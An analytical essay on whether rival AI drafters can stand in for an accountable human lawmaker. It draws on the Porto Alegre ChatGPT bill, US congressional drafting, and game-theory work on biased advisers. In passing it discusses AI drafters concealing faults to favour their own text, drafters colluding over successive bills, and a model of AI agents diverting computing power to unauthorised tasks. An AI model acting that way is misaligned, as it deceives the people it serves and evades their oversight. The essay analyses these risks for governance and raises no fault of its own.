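# Can Competing AI Drafters Replace an Accountable Human Drafter?

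## What an accountable drafter provides and what an AI drafter lacks

The people who approve a law seldom write it. Legislators vote on bills that staff lawyers, ministries or interest groups have prepared, and voters in a constitutional referendum vote yes or no on a text that a commission wrote. The drafter is whoever writes the text, and the ratifier is whoever accepts or rejects it. Ratifiers have usually had some power over drafters, because a human drafter has a name, a job and a reputation. They can call the drafter in to explain a clause and choose someone else next time.

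Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write candidate rules or values for humans to adopt or reject, an arrangement called propose-and-ratify. It is appealing because it leaves the final decision with people, but it also removes the person who used to be accountable for the draft. Whether competition among several AI drafters could make up for that loss depends on what the accountable person provided, which a small case from Brazil shows fairly well.

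### The water-meter bill

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, filed a bill that ChatGPT had written. He had asked ChatGPT for a municipal law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The published record of the city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre) includes his request and the reply, which had eight articles and a justification.

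The eight articles contained much more than the one thing requested. Owners had to report a theft at once. The department had 30 days to install a new meter, and if it missed the deadline, the owner owed nothing for water while the meter was missing. Another article weakened the protection Rosário wanted by letting the department charge for the new meter if the owner had been negligent, meaning that a lack of "adequate" security measures had led to the theft.

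Rosário's office pasted the text into the council's system unaltered. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), a length limit cut the justification off mid-sentence, and Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting staff told him. His office then asked ChatGPT for a shorter one. The drafting staff meanwhile recast the articles as an amendment to a 1987 law, cut one that let the water department issue supplementary rules, and replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which as written includes tenants. They kept all four unrequested additions. A committee opinion (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023) confirms that the bill then went through the usual review by the council's legal office and its constitution and justice committee. So the common description of the law as written entirely by ChatGPT is a little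 too strong.

The 36-member council passed the bill unanimously in October, and it took effect on 23 November as Município de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Six days later, Rosário announced on social media where the text had come from. In *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023), he said the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this earlier. To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* reports that he deliberately picked a boring subject so that the bill would pass easily. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the episode a "dangerous precedent" but said within about a day that he had changed his mind.

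The stakes were low and the councillors had the text in front of them, but they were wrong about who had thought it through. Rosário (2023) filed *Projeto de Lei Complementar* with his own name under a justification that ChatGPT had composed. He later said, as quoted by Global Voices, that he had liked the idea of the waiver on water bills and left it in "even though it wasn't mine". His colleagues had no reason to ask him whose idea it was.

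### Why ratifiers depend on the drafter

Ratifiers do not have time to read everything, so they have to take some things on trust. Warren Burke heads the US House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into bill text. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, gave the 2025 defence authorisation act as an example of the workload. The bill was 1,008 pages long when it left committee on a 57–1 vote. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the version the House passed included 338 of them and ran to 1,484 pages. It is hard to imagine any member reading all of that closely.

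Members also have less help than they used to. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staff were roughly 40 percent below their 1980 level, and that expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget offices was 45 percent below its mid-1970s level. Even bill summaries are scarce, so the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* describes a plan to use an AI tool to identify bills about to reach the floor, which analysts can then summarise first.

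Even reading every word would not be enough, because much of what a text does depends on how its clauses interact and on what the drafter left out. The title of the Porto Alegre bill described a ban on charging users for stolen meters, but an exception in the third paragraph of the revised article allowed the charge. Ratifiers also have limited options when they decide. Someone who dislikes a third of a draft may still accept it, because rejecting it would keep the status quo, which may be worse.

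Trust in the drafter fills the gap, but human drafters do not always deserve it. The technologist Bruce Schneier told the business magazine Raconteur that laws typically come from a paid intern or from model legislation that lobbyists supply, and that AI drafting is "just another flawed process". His point is fair, since AI would not always be replacing wise counsel. Still, a suspicious legislator can guess at the interests of a lobbyist's client, and an intern has a supervisor.

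### Five parts of accountability

The word "accountability" is used loosely in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens argued that without the possibility of some sanction there is only a "non-committal provision of information", though the forum need never use the sanction. He distinguished accountability from transparency because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

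Drafting requires a fifth element that is not on Bovens' list, someone who can still explain what a clause was meant to do. Laws stay in force for decades, and the people who apply them need that explanation when they run into cases nobody foresaw.

A human drafter's job includes a duty to explain the text. Burke describes drafting sessions in which his lawyers work through a bill with congressional staff, partly so that the staff can advise members on whether the text does what they intended. A chatbot will also explain its text. ChatGPT defended its additions by saying that the deadline would spare residents a long wait for drinking water and that the negligence rule would encourage them to protect their meters. These reasons are sensible, but it is unclear whether they had anything to do with how the clauses got there. Current systems can give long accounts of their reasoning, so Kay Firth-Butterfield,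 a lawyer McQue interviewed for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, goes too far in saying that an AI "can't explain why it put those words in those sentences". But such an account is more text from the same source, and a ratifier has little to check it against. People misstate their motives too, but they take a risk when they do.

An AI drafter is more available for questions than an overworked staff lawyer, since any councillor can query a chatbot at any hour. But ratifiers have to know that there is an AI to question, and in Porto Alegre they did not. They also need to reach the same respondent. If a colleague of Rosário's had opened ChatGPT that December to ask about the negligence article, the system would have had no access to his conversation. Companies also change their models on their own schedule. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could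 Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist who worries about sudden model changes and the leverage vendors would gain, and who wants systems that leave a person answerable for "who did what, when".

A ratifier can judge an AI's draft the same way it would judge a lawyer's. It can also judge the system by testing it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, suggested to McQue that trained humans and language models could search the same draft legislation for errors to see which finds more. Judging conduct is harder. Whether a drafter was careless or secretly serving someone else is a question about a person, and when the drafter is a chatbot, the blame tends to fall on whoever used it. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of an amendment that still contained part of a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp. Luna received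 the criticism, declined to pass it on to her aide, and said that "most staff use it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which carries reporting by The Washington Post.

A chatbot has no salary or career to lose. An office can cancel its subscription, but the developer then loses only one customer, and people disagree about how far the developer or the user should answer for the text. Human drafters are not strictly disciplined either. House staff who break the chamber's AI rules can in theory lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody the Post's reporters asked knew of any case of formal discipline. Bovens' definition requires only that consequences be possible, though a penalty that nobody has seen imposed probably frightens few people.

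The AI drafter does worst on the fifth part. Suppose a clerk at the Porto Alegre water department has to decide whether an unlocked gate counts as a lack of adequate security measures. A human drafter might remember, for example, that the clause was aimed at owners who had ignored a warning, or that the department had asked for it. Courts differ on how much weight to give such recollections, but officials and later drafters find them useful. The Porto Alegre clause has no such history to recall. Rosário's request did not mention negligence, and the justification only restates the rule and praises it. Human memory also has limits. At Burke's office, the share of attorneys with 30 or more years of service fell from 19 percent to 9 percent between 2018 and April 2025. That leaves the office with less institutional memory, but still more than a chat log provides.

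### AI drafting in 2026

Few parliaments report using AI to draft bills. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global association of parliaments. Of the 115 parliaments and chambers that responded, 3 percent used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, and 27 percent planned to. Bar-Siman-Tov also notes that legislators may be using chatbots privately without anyone reporting it.

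Legislators and their staff in the United States already use AI to draft legislation. Both chambers of Congress have cleared chatbots for official work, and the House's guidance allows the use of AI to help with a bill but not to finalise one. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI to write legislation and almost everything else. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a group of House conservatives released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with their own AI tool for generating legislation that complies with the Senate's budget rules.

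Much of the resulting text goes to Burke's office. The main account of the strain there is a Politico report by Owen Dahlkamp, who interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* relayed his findings in August 2026 and checked them against Burke's testimony. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than writing them from scratch would take. The faults are small and easy to miss. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said AI has trouble telling whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Another source described bills that define "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wrong citations to existing statutes are another problem.

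Requests to the office rose 5.7 percent over 13 months, from 21,979 to 23,239. The most widely repeated figure, a 72 percent rise, covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The case for a crisis therefore depends on the time needed to repair drafts rather than the number of requests. The evidence on repair time is one anonymous estimate and Burke's statement in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside, whether a person or a computer wrote it, often takes much longer to review. Politico found no wholly AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber.

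*Fluência sem compreensão* (2026), a study from Brazil's Senate, describes the same shift in general terms, saying that ungoverned use of AI moves the bottleneck in lawmaking from writing bills to verifying them. Verification has also become easier to skip. In 2025 Burke's office opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. Burke presented it as a way to save his lawyers' time, and it probably does, but it also lets a bill pass through the office without a lawyer there considering what the bill would do.

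Better models may well eliminate most drafting errors, but they will not by themselves restore anyone's knowledge of the bill. Congressional staff seem to be losing that knowledge too. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which drew on Politico's interviews, reports that staff who have AI write their proposals no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". Those staff would otherwise answer questions about the bill on the drafter's behalf.

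Executive governments are also turning to AI to help draft laws and rules. Stokel-Walker reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini in writing rules, and that New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill, a use that gives AI some of the explaining as well as the writing. The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when it announced a system that would draft new laws, review existing ones and propose amendments as court rulings came in.

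### Rival drafters as a remedy

One proposed response to the lack of anyone accountable for an AI's draft is to have two or more systems from different developers write competing drafts for the same ratifier and criticise each other's work. Humans would then choose one draft or send them all back. The technologist Eric Drexler has put forward a version of this proposal. The hope is that the rival systems would search the drafts for faults, omissions and hidden interests, a task ratifiers cannot manage alone. In Porto Alegre, a rival system's criticism might have alerted the council to a negligence exception in the bill that nobody had requested.

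One view is that rivalry between AI drafters can replace accountability, because a ratifier who receives thorough criticism of every draft no longer needs a drafter to blame. A second view is that it cannot, because criticism is dependable only when the critics have something to lose. A third is that rivalry can supplement accountability by finding faults for accountable humans to act on, but cannot replace those humans.

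## The case that competition can replace accountability

Punishing a drafter benefits a ratifier only if it leads to better drafts. The threat of punishment discourages a human drafter from hiding things, and supporters of rival drafting argue that a competitor can do the same. If another drafter gains whenever the ratifier learns about a hidden clause, hiding the clause stops working, and it matters much less whether anyone could dismiss the drafter.

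Drexler has made this argument informally, in discussing how to organise AI systems. Economists and computer scientists have developed mathematical versions. These are more useful for judging the proposal because they show when a rival's criticism protects the ratifier and when it does harm.

### Drexler's division of roles

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, rejects the assumption that advanced AI has to be a single entity that people must either trust or fear. He would split any large task into four roles. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. Humans choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, competing on reliability and cost. Further systems monitor the work and report to humans, who can revise the plan.

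In Porto Alegre, Drexler's arrangement would have given the council several bills on stolen meters and separate AI advisers to help it choose among them. A monitor would also have partly made up for the lack of a human drafter to ask. It could have reported how the water department was applying the negligence clause, so that the council could amend the clause, though it could not have said what the clause was meant to do.

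Drexler's main claim is that a group of AI systems can be trustworthy even if no member is. He expects the arrangement to build on whatever imperfect alignment each system already has. He also argues that designers can readily prevent collusion by keeping the systems varied and limiting their contact. Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

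Drexler's essay does not explain in any detail why a critic would point out real faults rather than invent some. A system that favours its own draft has a reason to attack even a good rival draft. The economics of biased advice deals with this problem directly.

### Advisers who lean in opposite directions

Suppose a council must decide how many days a water department should have to replace a stolen meter. The ideal deadline is between 0 and 90 days. Two experts know what it is, but the council does not. Each expert is biased. An expert close to the department might always want ten days more than the ideal, and an expert close to the residents might want fewer days than the ideal. The experts can say anything without penalty, and the council cannot check what they say.

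Krishna and Morgan analysed this kind of problem in *A Model of Expertise* (1999). In their model, the ideal decision, called the state θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the decision maker chooses y, her payoff is −(y − θ)², so her loss grows with the square of her error. An expert with bias b has a payoff of −(y − (θ + b))². The experts speak in turn, each hears what the other says, and everyone knows the biases.

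A lone expert cannot convey the exact figure. The council knows that if it believed exact figures, the expert would skew them, so only vague advice is credible. If the expert's bias is 1/40 of the 90-day scale, or a little over two days, the council can learn at most which of four ranges contains the ideal: under 9 days, 9 to 27, 27 to 54, or above 54. If the bias is 1/9, or ten days, the council can learn only whether the ideal is above or below 25 days.

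The table shows the council's expected loss under different arrangements. Krishna and Morgan give the middle four figures, and the first and last follow from their formulas. The right-hand column converts each loss into a typical error in days.

| Whom the council consults | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0833 | 26.0 days |
| An expert with bias 1/9 | 0.0332 | 16.4 days |
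| An expert with bias 1/40 | 0.0083 | 8.2 days |
| Both, each unaware of the other | 0.0081 | 8.1 days |
| Both, each aware of the other and both influencing the decision | 0.0247 | 14.1 days |
| An expert with bias 1/9, after one biased the other way | 0.0009 | 2.7 days |

When both experts lean the same way, the council never gains by adding the more biased one. The expert who speaks first can exaggerate, knowing that the other will go along with it, so the council has to discount what both say. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, because bad advice drives out good.

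Opposed biases produce a different result. Suppose the ideal deadline is 30 days. The residents' adviser, who wants a shorter one, speaks first, and the department's adviser, who wants 40, speaks second. The council follows the first adviser unless the second names a figure at least 20 days higher. If the residents' adviser truthfully says 30, the department's adviser could object and get 50, but 50 is as far from 40 as 30 is, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the residents' adviser says 25, the department's adviser can object and get 45, which it much prefers to 25. The residents' adviser would then end up with a longer deadline than if it had been honest, so it tells the truth.

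The rule works for every ideal deadline below 70 days. Above that, an objection would have to name a figure beyond the end of the scale, so the threat no longer works. The council therefore learns the exact answer over seven-ninths of the range from two advisers it has no reason to trust, however large the first adviser's bias is.

Krishna and Morgan show that two experts with opposed biases convey nothing if both are extremists, meaning that each one's bias is at least half the scale, or 45 days here. This result holds in the equilibria the paper considers, where the decision never falls as the ideal rises. One extremist can still be useful if the other expert is more moderate and speaks last. With biases of −1/2 and 1/3 of the scale, the council learns the exact figure whenever it is below 30 days, but it learns nothing if the same two experts speak in the reverse order.

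These results describe the most informative equilibrium, and there is always another in which the council ignores everyone. The experts in the model also know the same things, so the benefit of consulting several comes entirely from their rivalry. Real drafters would know different things, which gives the ratifier a further reason to consult more than one. If the experts speak simultaneously, the best equilibrium reveals everything, but Krishna and Morgan note that it breaks down if the experts' information contains even the slightest error.

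The model's results on the question Drexler left open are encouraging for rival drafting. A thoroughly self-interested critic can still be useful if its bias is opposite to the drafter's. But hiring a second drafter with the same bias as the first may leave the ratifier worse informed than before.

### The weighted alignment condition

Choosing a constitution is very different from choosing a number with the help of two experts. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to any number of AI systems, any set of options and conversations over many rounds. They asked when a person who deals with several misaligned systems does about as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system.

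Let u(a, y) be the value to the user, between 0 and 1, of taking action a when the state of the world is y. For a ratifier, the action is adopting a particular text, and the state covers the facts she does not know, such as how the clauses will interact. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value of the same outcome to AI system i. The weighted alignment condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

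|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the systems' goals stays within ε of the user's own goals, apart from a fixed offset. No single system's goals have to be that close to hers. Such weights must exist, but she does not have to know them or do any averaging.

An AI drafter's goals here are the outcomes that its training, its developer or its instructions steer it towards, whether or not it has desires. A prompt can be enough to set these goals. For example, the benchmark in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives a language model the payoff formula that Krishna and Morgan used, with the bias written into the instructions.

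The condition also explains the earlier results on opposed biases. If the payoffs are squared losses, the weighted average of the experts' payoffs differs from the decision maker's payoff only by a constant whenever the weighted average of the experts' biases is zero. Biases of −0.1 and 0.2 average to zero with weights of two-thirds and one-third, but no weights can make two positive biases do so.

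Collina and colleagues give two main reasons to think the condition could hold in practice. One is that commercial interests may offset each other. In their example, a doctor consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also its sponsor's products. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so if all the companies take part, the distortions cancel and the average of the systems matches the doctor's goals. Interests in a bill sometimes offset each other in the same way, for example when landlords and tenants each sponsor a drafter.

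The other reason is that developers may all aim at the same target and miss it in random directions, in which case the average of many attempts would be close to the target. But this may take many independent systems. By the paper's formula, 335 would be enough to bring the simple average within 0.1 of the ratifier's values with 95 percent probability, for a choice between two texts with ten possible states of the world. The formula is cautious, so fewer may well be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies build leading models, so offsetting interests look more promising.

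### Why the ratifier loses at most 2ε

The cleanest version of the result uses what Collina and colleagues call the best-AI selection game. Each developer commits to a policy, a fixed way for its system to respond in conversation. The user evaluates all the systems, consults only the one that serves her best on average, and acts on what she learns. The payoff to every system, including the ones she did not pick, depends on what she does.

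By the theorem, the user's expected value in any equilibrium of this game is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would give her. The proof follows, with the user recast as the ratifier and the systems as drafters.

1. Take any equilibrium, that is, a set of policies from which no drafter can gain by changing its own policy alone. Call the ratifier's expected value V, and call the value she would get from a perfectly aligned drafter V\*. Suppose that V is less than V\* − 2ε.
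2. Any drafter could switch to the policy that a perfectly aligned drafter would use. The ratifier would then pick that drafter, because it offers her V\* and nobody else offers as much. The outcome is the same whichever drafter makes the switch.
3. Since the starting point is an equilibrium, no drafter gains from the switch. Each one therefore values the aligned outcome no more than the equilibrium outcome.
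4. If that is true of each drafter, it is also true of their weighted average.
5. By the weighted alignment condition, this average is at least V\* − c − ε in the aligned outcome and at most V − c + ε in equilibrium. So V\* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which means that V is at least V\* − 2ε. That contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Informally, if the ratifier is getting a bad deal, the drafters are also getting a bad deal on average, so at least one of them would do better by being candid. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof uses this condition only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned policy, so it need not hold for every outcome.

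They also prove versions in which the user consults every system instead of picking one. The simplest gives the same 2ε bound if a perfectly aligned system could lead her to her best action. Another allows for an imperfect decision maker who is only more likely to choose better options than worse ones. Her guarantee is looser because it includes extra terms for her own errors.

A choice between two texts illustrates the argument. The ratifier is inclined to adopt Text B, which has a fault she has not noticed. The numbers are each text's value to each party, taking the fault into account.

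| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifier | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Drafter 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Drafter 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two drafters | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If drafter 1 were the ratifier's only source of advice, it would keep quiet about the fault because it prefers B. Drafter 2 gets 0.35 if B passes and 0.60 if A does, so it gains 0.25 by exposing the fault. The ratifier then switches to A and gains 0.10. The average of the two drafters' values matches hers exactly, so ε is zero and, by the theorem, she should lose nothing, which is the result here.

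Drafter 2 is no more faithful to the ratifier than drafter 1, since each misvalues text B by 0.15. If B were the better text, worth 0.70 to the ratifier, the same biases would make it worth 0.85 to drafter 1 and 0.55 to drafter 2. Drafter 2 would then have a reason to criticize B, and drafter 1 would gain 0.25 by showing that the criticism was wrong.

This is the best reply to the complaint that an AI drafter has nothing to lose. In the example, drafter 2 loses 0.25 if it stays silent. The ratifier's decision causes this loss, so no forum has to investigate the drafter or impose a penalty. But the argument requires a drafter whose behaviour responds to which text wins, and a chatbot that writes whatever its user requests may not meet that condition.

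### What commitment and rivalry each contribute

The 2ε guarantee covers cases in which Krishna and Morgan found advice worthless. Two extremists with biases of −1/2 and 1/2 satisfy the weighted alignment condition exactly, with equal weights, yet they convey nothing in Krishna and Morgan's model. The results differ because Collina and colleagues let the advisers commit to a policy in advance.

Commitment matters because even an extremely biased expert would often rather have the decision maker learn the truth than learn nothing. With a bias of 1/2, the expert's expected loss is 1/4 if she learns the truth and 1/3 if she learns nothing. But she cannot rely on what the expert says if it is free to distort the truth, so they miss the outcome both prefer. If the expert could commit in advance to how it reports, it would reveal everything. In this model, a lone expert would do the same, so competition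 adds nothing to the effect of commitment.

Rivalry is needed where an adviser's interests conflict more sharply with the user's, as in a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues. A judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor discloses nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer labels as innocent every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which creates just enough doubt to get those guilty defendants acquitted. The judge then gets 5/3 on average. When the two lawyers take each other into account, she gets the full 2 in every equilibrium.

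So the drafters have to respond to one another, because a variety of biased sources is not enough by itself. That is a reason to let rival drafters read each other's texts before the ratifier decides, but only if their biases are opposed. In Krishna and Morgan's example, two experts with the same leaning were much more informative when neither knew about the other.

Commitment may also be the strongest part of the case for AI drafters in particular. A human drafter can promise to be candid and then break the promise, and accountability works by punishing the drafter afterwards. Releasing a model largely fixes its behaviour, so a ratifier could test it on hundreds of sample bills before relying on it, which nobody can do with a staff lawyer. Such testing could replace much of the need for sanctions, provided the model behaves on the job as it did in the tests.

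It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. A ratifier would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the AI model. Collina and colleagues note that models of advice without commitment may describe AI agents better as the agents carry more memory between sessions. Krishna and Morgan's more pessimistic results hold in those models.

### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of misaligned systems can match a person's values better than any single system does. Their first test used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the user, rating each action from 0 to 100 as an ordinary person relying on gut feeling. They then had a larger model rephrase the instruction in 100 ways and used each version to produce a slightly different rater. A second test used MovieLens, a database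 of film ratings. The average human rating of each film stood in for the user, and the 100 raters again came from variations on one prompt.

With all 100 raters available, the best weighted combination had about 52 percent less mean squared error than the best single rater on ETHICS items that the researchers had held back when fitting the weights. On held-back MovieLens items, the reduction was 71 percent when the weights had to add up to 1 and 75 percent when they did not. The best combinations used only some of the raters, on average about 18 for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens when the weights did not have to add up to 1.

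Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single rater. This rules out the shortcut of merging all the drafts into one compromise text. It does not count against the theorem, which relies on competition and involves no averaging.

The 100 "models" were one model with 100 prompts, so the results are weak evidence about systems from different companies. In the ETHICS test, the same model also played both the user and the raters, so any bias built into it would have affected both equally and would not have counted as error. MovieLens is the better test because its target came from people, although film ratings are a milder subject than the distribution of power in a constitution.

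In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Collina and colleagues renamed the condition "market alignment" and added tests that address some of these concerns. One test used prompts describing six quite different characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, or fans of six film genres, and the results were similar. Another used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from human respondents and from nine language models. For each of 50 people sampled from a survey panel, the researchers looked for the mix of models that best matched that person's answers. The best mix consistently beat the best single model, and error generally fell as they added models. This test is the most relevant because it uses different models and real political opinions.

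These experiments measured whether a good mixture exists. They did not involve competition, since no model was trying to influence anyone. To study competition, the researchers computed equilibria of small games with five or six simulated advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and sometimes exactly that well, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. In most cases, adding a second adviser produced a large part of the gain. *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the version of the paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, adds in its abstract that competition does not always help when the condition fails.

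### Drafters that act together

Two drafters may still gain by changing their strategies together, because an equilibrium only rules out gains for a drafter that changes its strategy alone. In the two-text example, drafter 1 gains only 0.05 from text B, too little to compensate drafter 2 for a loss of 0.25. Over a series of bills, though, each might stay silent about the faults that matter most to the other. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned adviser with no rivals, cautions that broad claims about equilibria with several advisers are delicate. It cites earlier work that found competition to be at least as informative as collusion, but only under certain conditions.

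Competition may also restrain AI systems less when the possible damage falls on everyone. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes useful computing more valuable, and the resulting prices draw agents back to productive work. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone. That risk weakens the restraint because it reduces the return to production more than the reward from diverting. Pinter's central estimates imply fairly little diversion for now, but they are not strong evidence because they come from asking AI models for plausible numbers. The parallel with drafting is also loose, since the restraint in the model comes from prices, not criticism.

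### One text for many people

The 2ε guarantee protects one user with one set of values. But the members of a legislature or an electorate want different things, and a ratified text applies to all of them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the guarantee when users differ.

With many users, the result depends on whether each AI provider can treat each user differently, as a chatbot with a memory of past conversations might, or must use one public policy for everyone. The starting condition is a many-user version of weighted alignment, which requires that each provider's goals split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's own goals roughly match some weighted mix of the parts that concern her. If providers can treat users differently, this condition is enough to give every user nearly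 what a perfectly aligned provider would, based on the information that the providers share. If they must use a single public policy, it is not enough, and there can be equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful.

Their proof of the second result applies to, say, a dispute between property owners and tenants over a bill. Suppose drafter 1 puts a weight of 1/4 on owners understanding the bill and 3/4 on tenants not understanding it, and drafter 2 has the reverse preferences. Anything a drafter explains in public reaches both groups. Each drafter gets 3/4 if both stay silent but only 1/4 if either explains the bill, so both stay silent and neither group understands it. If the drafters could talk to each group privately, drafter 1 would inform the owners and drafter 2 the tenants. Everyone would then understand the bill, and competition would have left both drafters with 1/4, less than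 they would have got if both had stayed silent.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee for public policies. Each drafter's goals must be approximately a mix of the users' goals, with no negative weights, and every user's goals must have positive weight with at least one drafter. This excludes any drafter who benefits from keeping some group uninformed, which is a lot to ask in politics. The guarantee is also fragile. In one of the paper's examples, a provider serves a user perfectly until a newcomer arrives whom the provider would prefer to keep uninformed. The provider then stops giving information publicly, and the original user's value drops from 1 to 2/3. If the provider could treat each user separately, the newcomer's arrival would not affect the original user.

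Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against the OpinionQA surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition fit fairly well, and the fit improved as they added models, although some groups were consistently harder to match. Among political groups, the hardest was people who call themselves very conservative. The stronger condition had errors about 30 to 40 percent larger, and its guarantee also weakens when no model gives much weight to a particular group. With only the best single model, the worst-served political group could lose about 14ε. If ε were 0.05, that would be 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very weak guarantee. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the problem, so variety among drafters seems to matter even more when the text is public.

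A supporter of rival drafting could respond by separating the text from the advice. Everyone would vote on the same drafts, but each voter would consult an AI adviser privately, and competition among the advisers would keep them candid. This seems sensible, but the theorem does not quite cover it, because each user's payoff in the model depends only on her own action, while a voter's payoff depends on what the majority chooses.

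Better information would not settle disagreements about values either. Suppose a second group of voters values text A at 0.4 and text B at 0.7, while the first still values them at 0.6 and 0.5. Even if rival drafters explained both texts perfectly, the first group would still prefer A and the second would prefer B.

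## The case that scrutiny is not accountability

The mathematical case for competition covers only what happens up to the ratifier's choice of a text. Some of a law's faults appear years later, in disputes that nobody foresaw during the debate. Opponents of rival drafting accept that an AI critic can find faults in a draft, but they argue that accountability also requires someone to answer for the text in the years after the vote and to bear some of the consequences if it was bad.

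Bovens similarly treats accountability as looking back at what an actor has done, and he separates it from consultation because consultation feeds into a later decision. A rival's criticism of a draft before the vote belongs with consultation. He allows that accountability also has a preventive side. A supporter of competition could fairly claim that it produces some of the same caution by other means.

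### The five parts compared

| Part of accountability | Does competition supply it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the text | In part | The drafter's reasons for a clause |
| Answering questions | Yes, if the rules oblige drafters to reply | Little |
| Facing judgement | Yes for the text, hardly for the drafter's conduct | A way to tell carelessness from disloyalty |
| Facing consequences | No, apart from losing the contest | Anyone who bears the cost of a bad text |
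| Explaining the text years later | No, apart from a record of the debate | Anyone who can say what a clause was for |

Competition is most useful for questioning a draft. A rival system can review the draft overnight and raise points that would never occur to a busy councillor. Bovens' definition of accountability also requires the drafter to have a duty to respond, but the ratifier can create that duty by disqualifying any draft whose author leaves a question unanswered.

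Explanation is harder for competing drafters to provide. Each would describe its own clauses favourably and its rival would correct the description, so the Porto Alegre council would probably have learned what the negligence exception did. But it would not have learned why the exception was there, because the rival had no part in writing it. Two texts are also easier to judge side by side than one alone, but comparing them reveals little about whether the losing drafter made an honest mistake.

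Rival drafting falls short of accountability mainly because the drafters face no consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets out a scale, based partly on Bovens' conditions, for grading how societies govern AI. An arrangement fails on accountability if any one condition, such as consequences, is absent. Rival drafting alone would therefore fail, however good the criticism was. This standard is strict, and a ratifier who cares only about getting a good text could reasonably reject it.

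Bovens' account does allow rival drafters a role in accountability, because the body that finds a fault need not be the one that imposes the penalty. Audit offices expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Rival drafters could similarly expose faults in a draft, but someone would still have to answer for it, as the minister does for the waste.

### What a losing drafter loses

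A chatbot has no office or clients to lose when a ratifier rejects its draft. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes how reputation, courts and peer review help people decide whom to trust. It observes that AI agents do not yet have equivalents and start out with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The remark concerns agents dealing with one another, but it applies equally to an agent drafting for a council.

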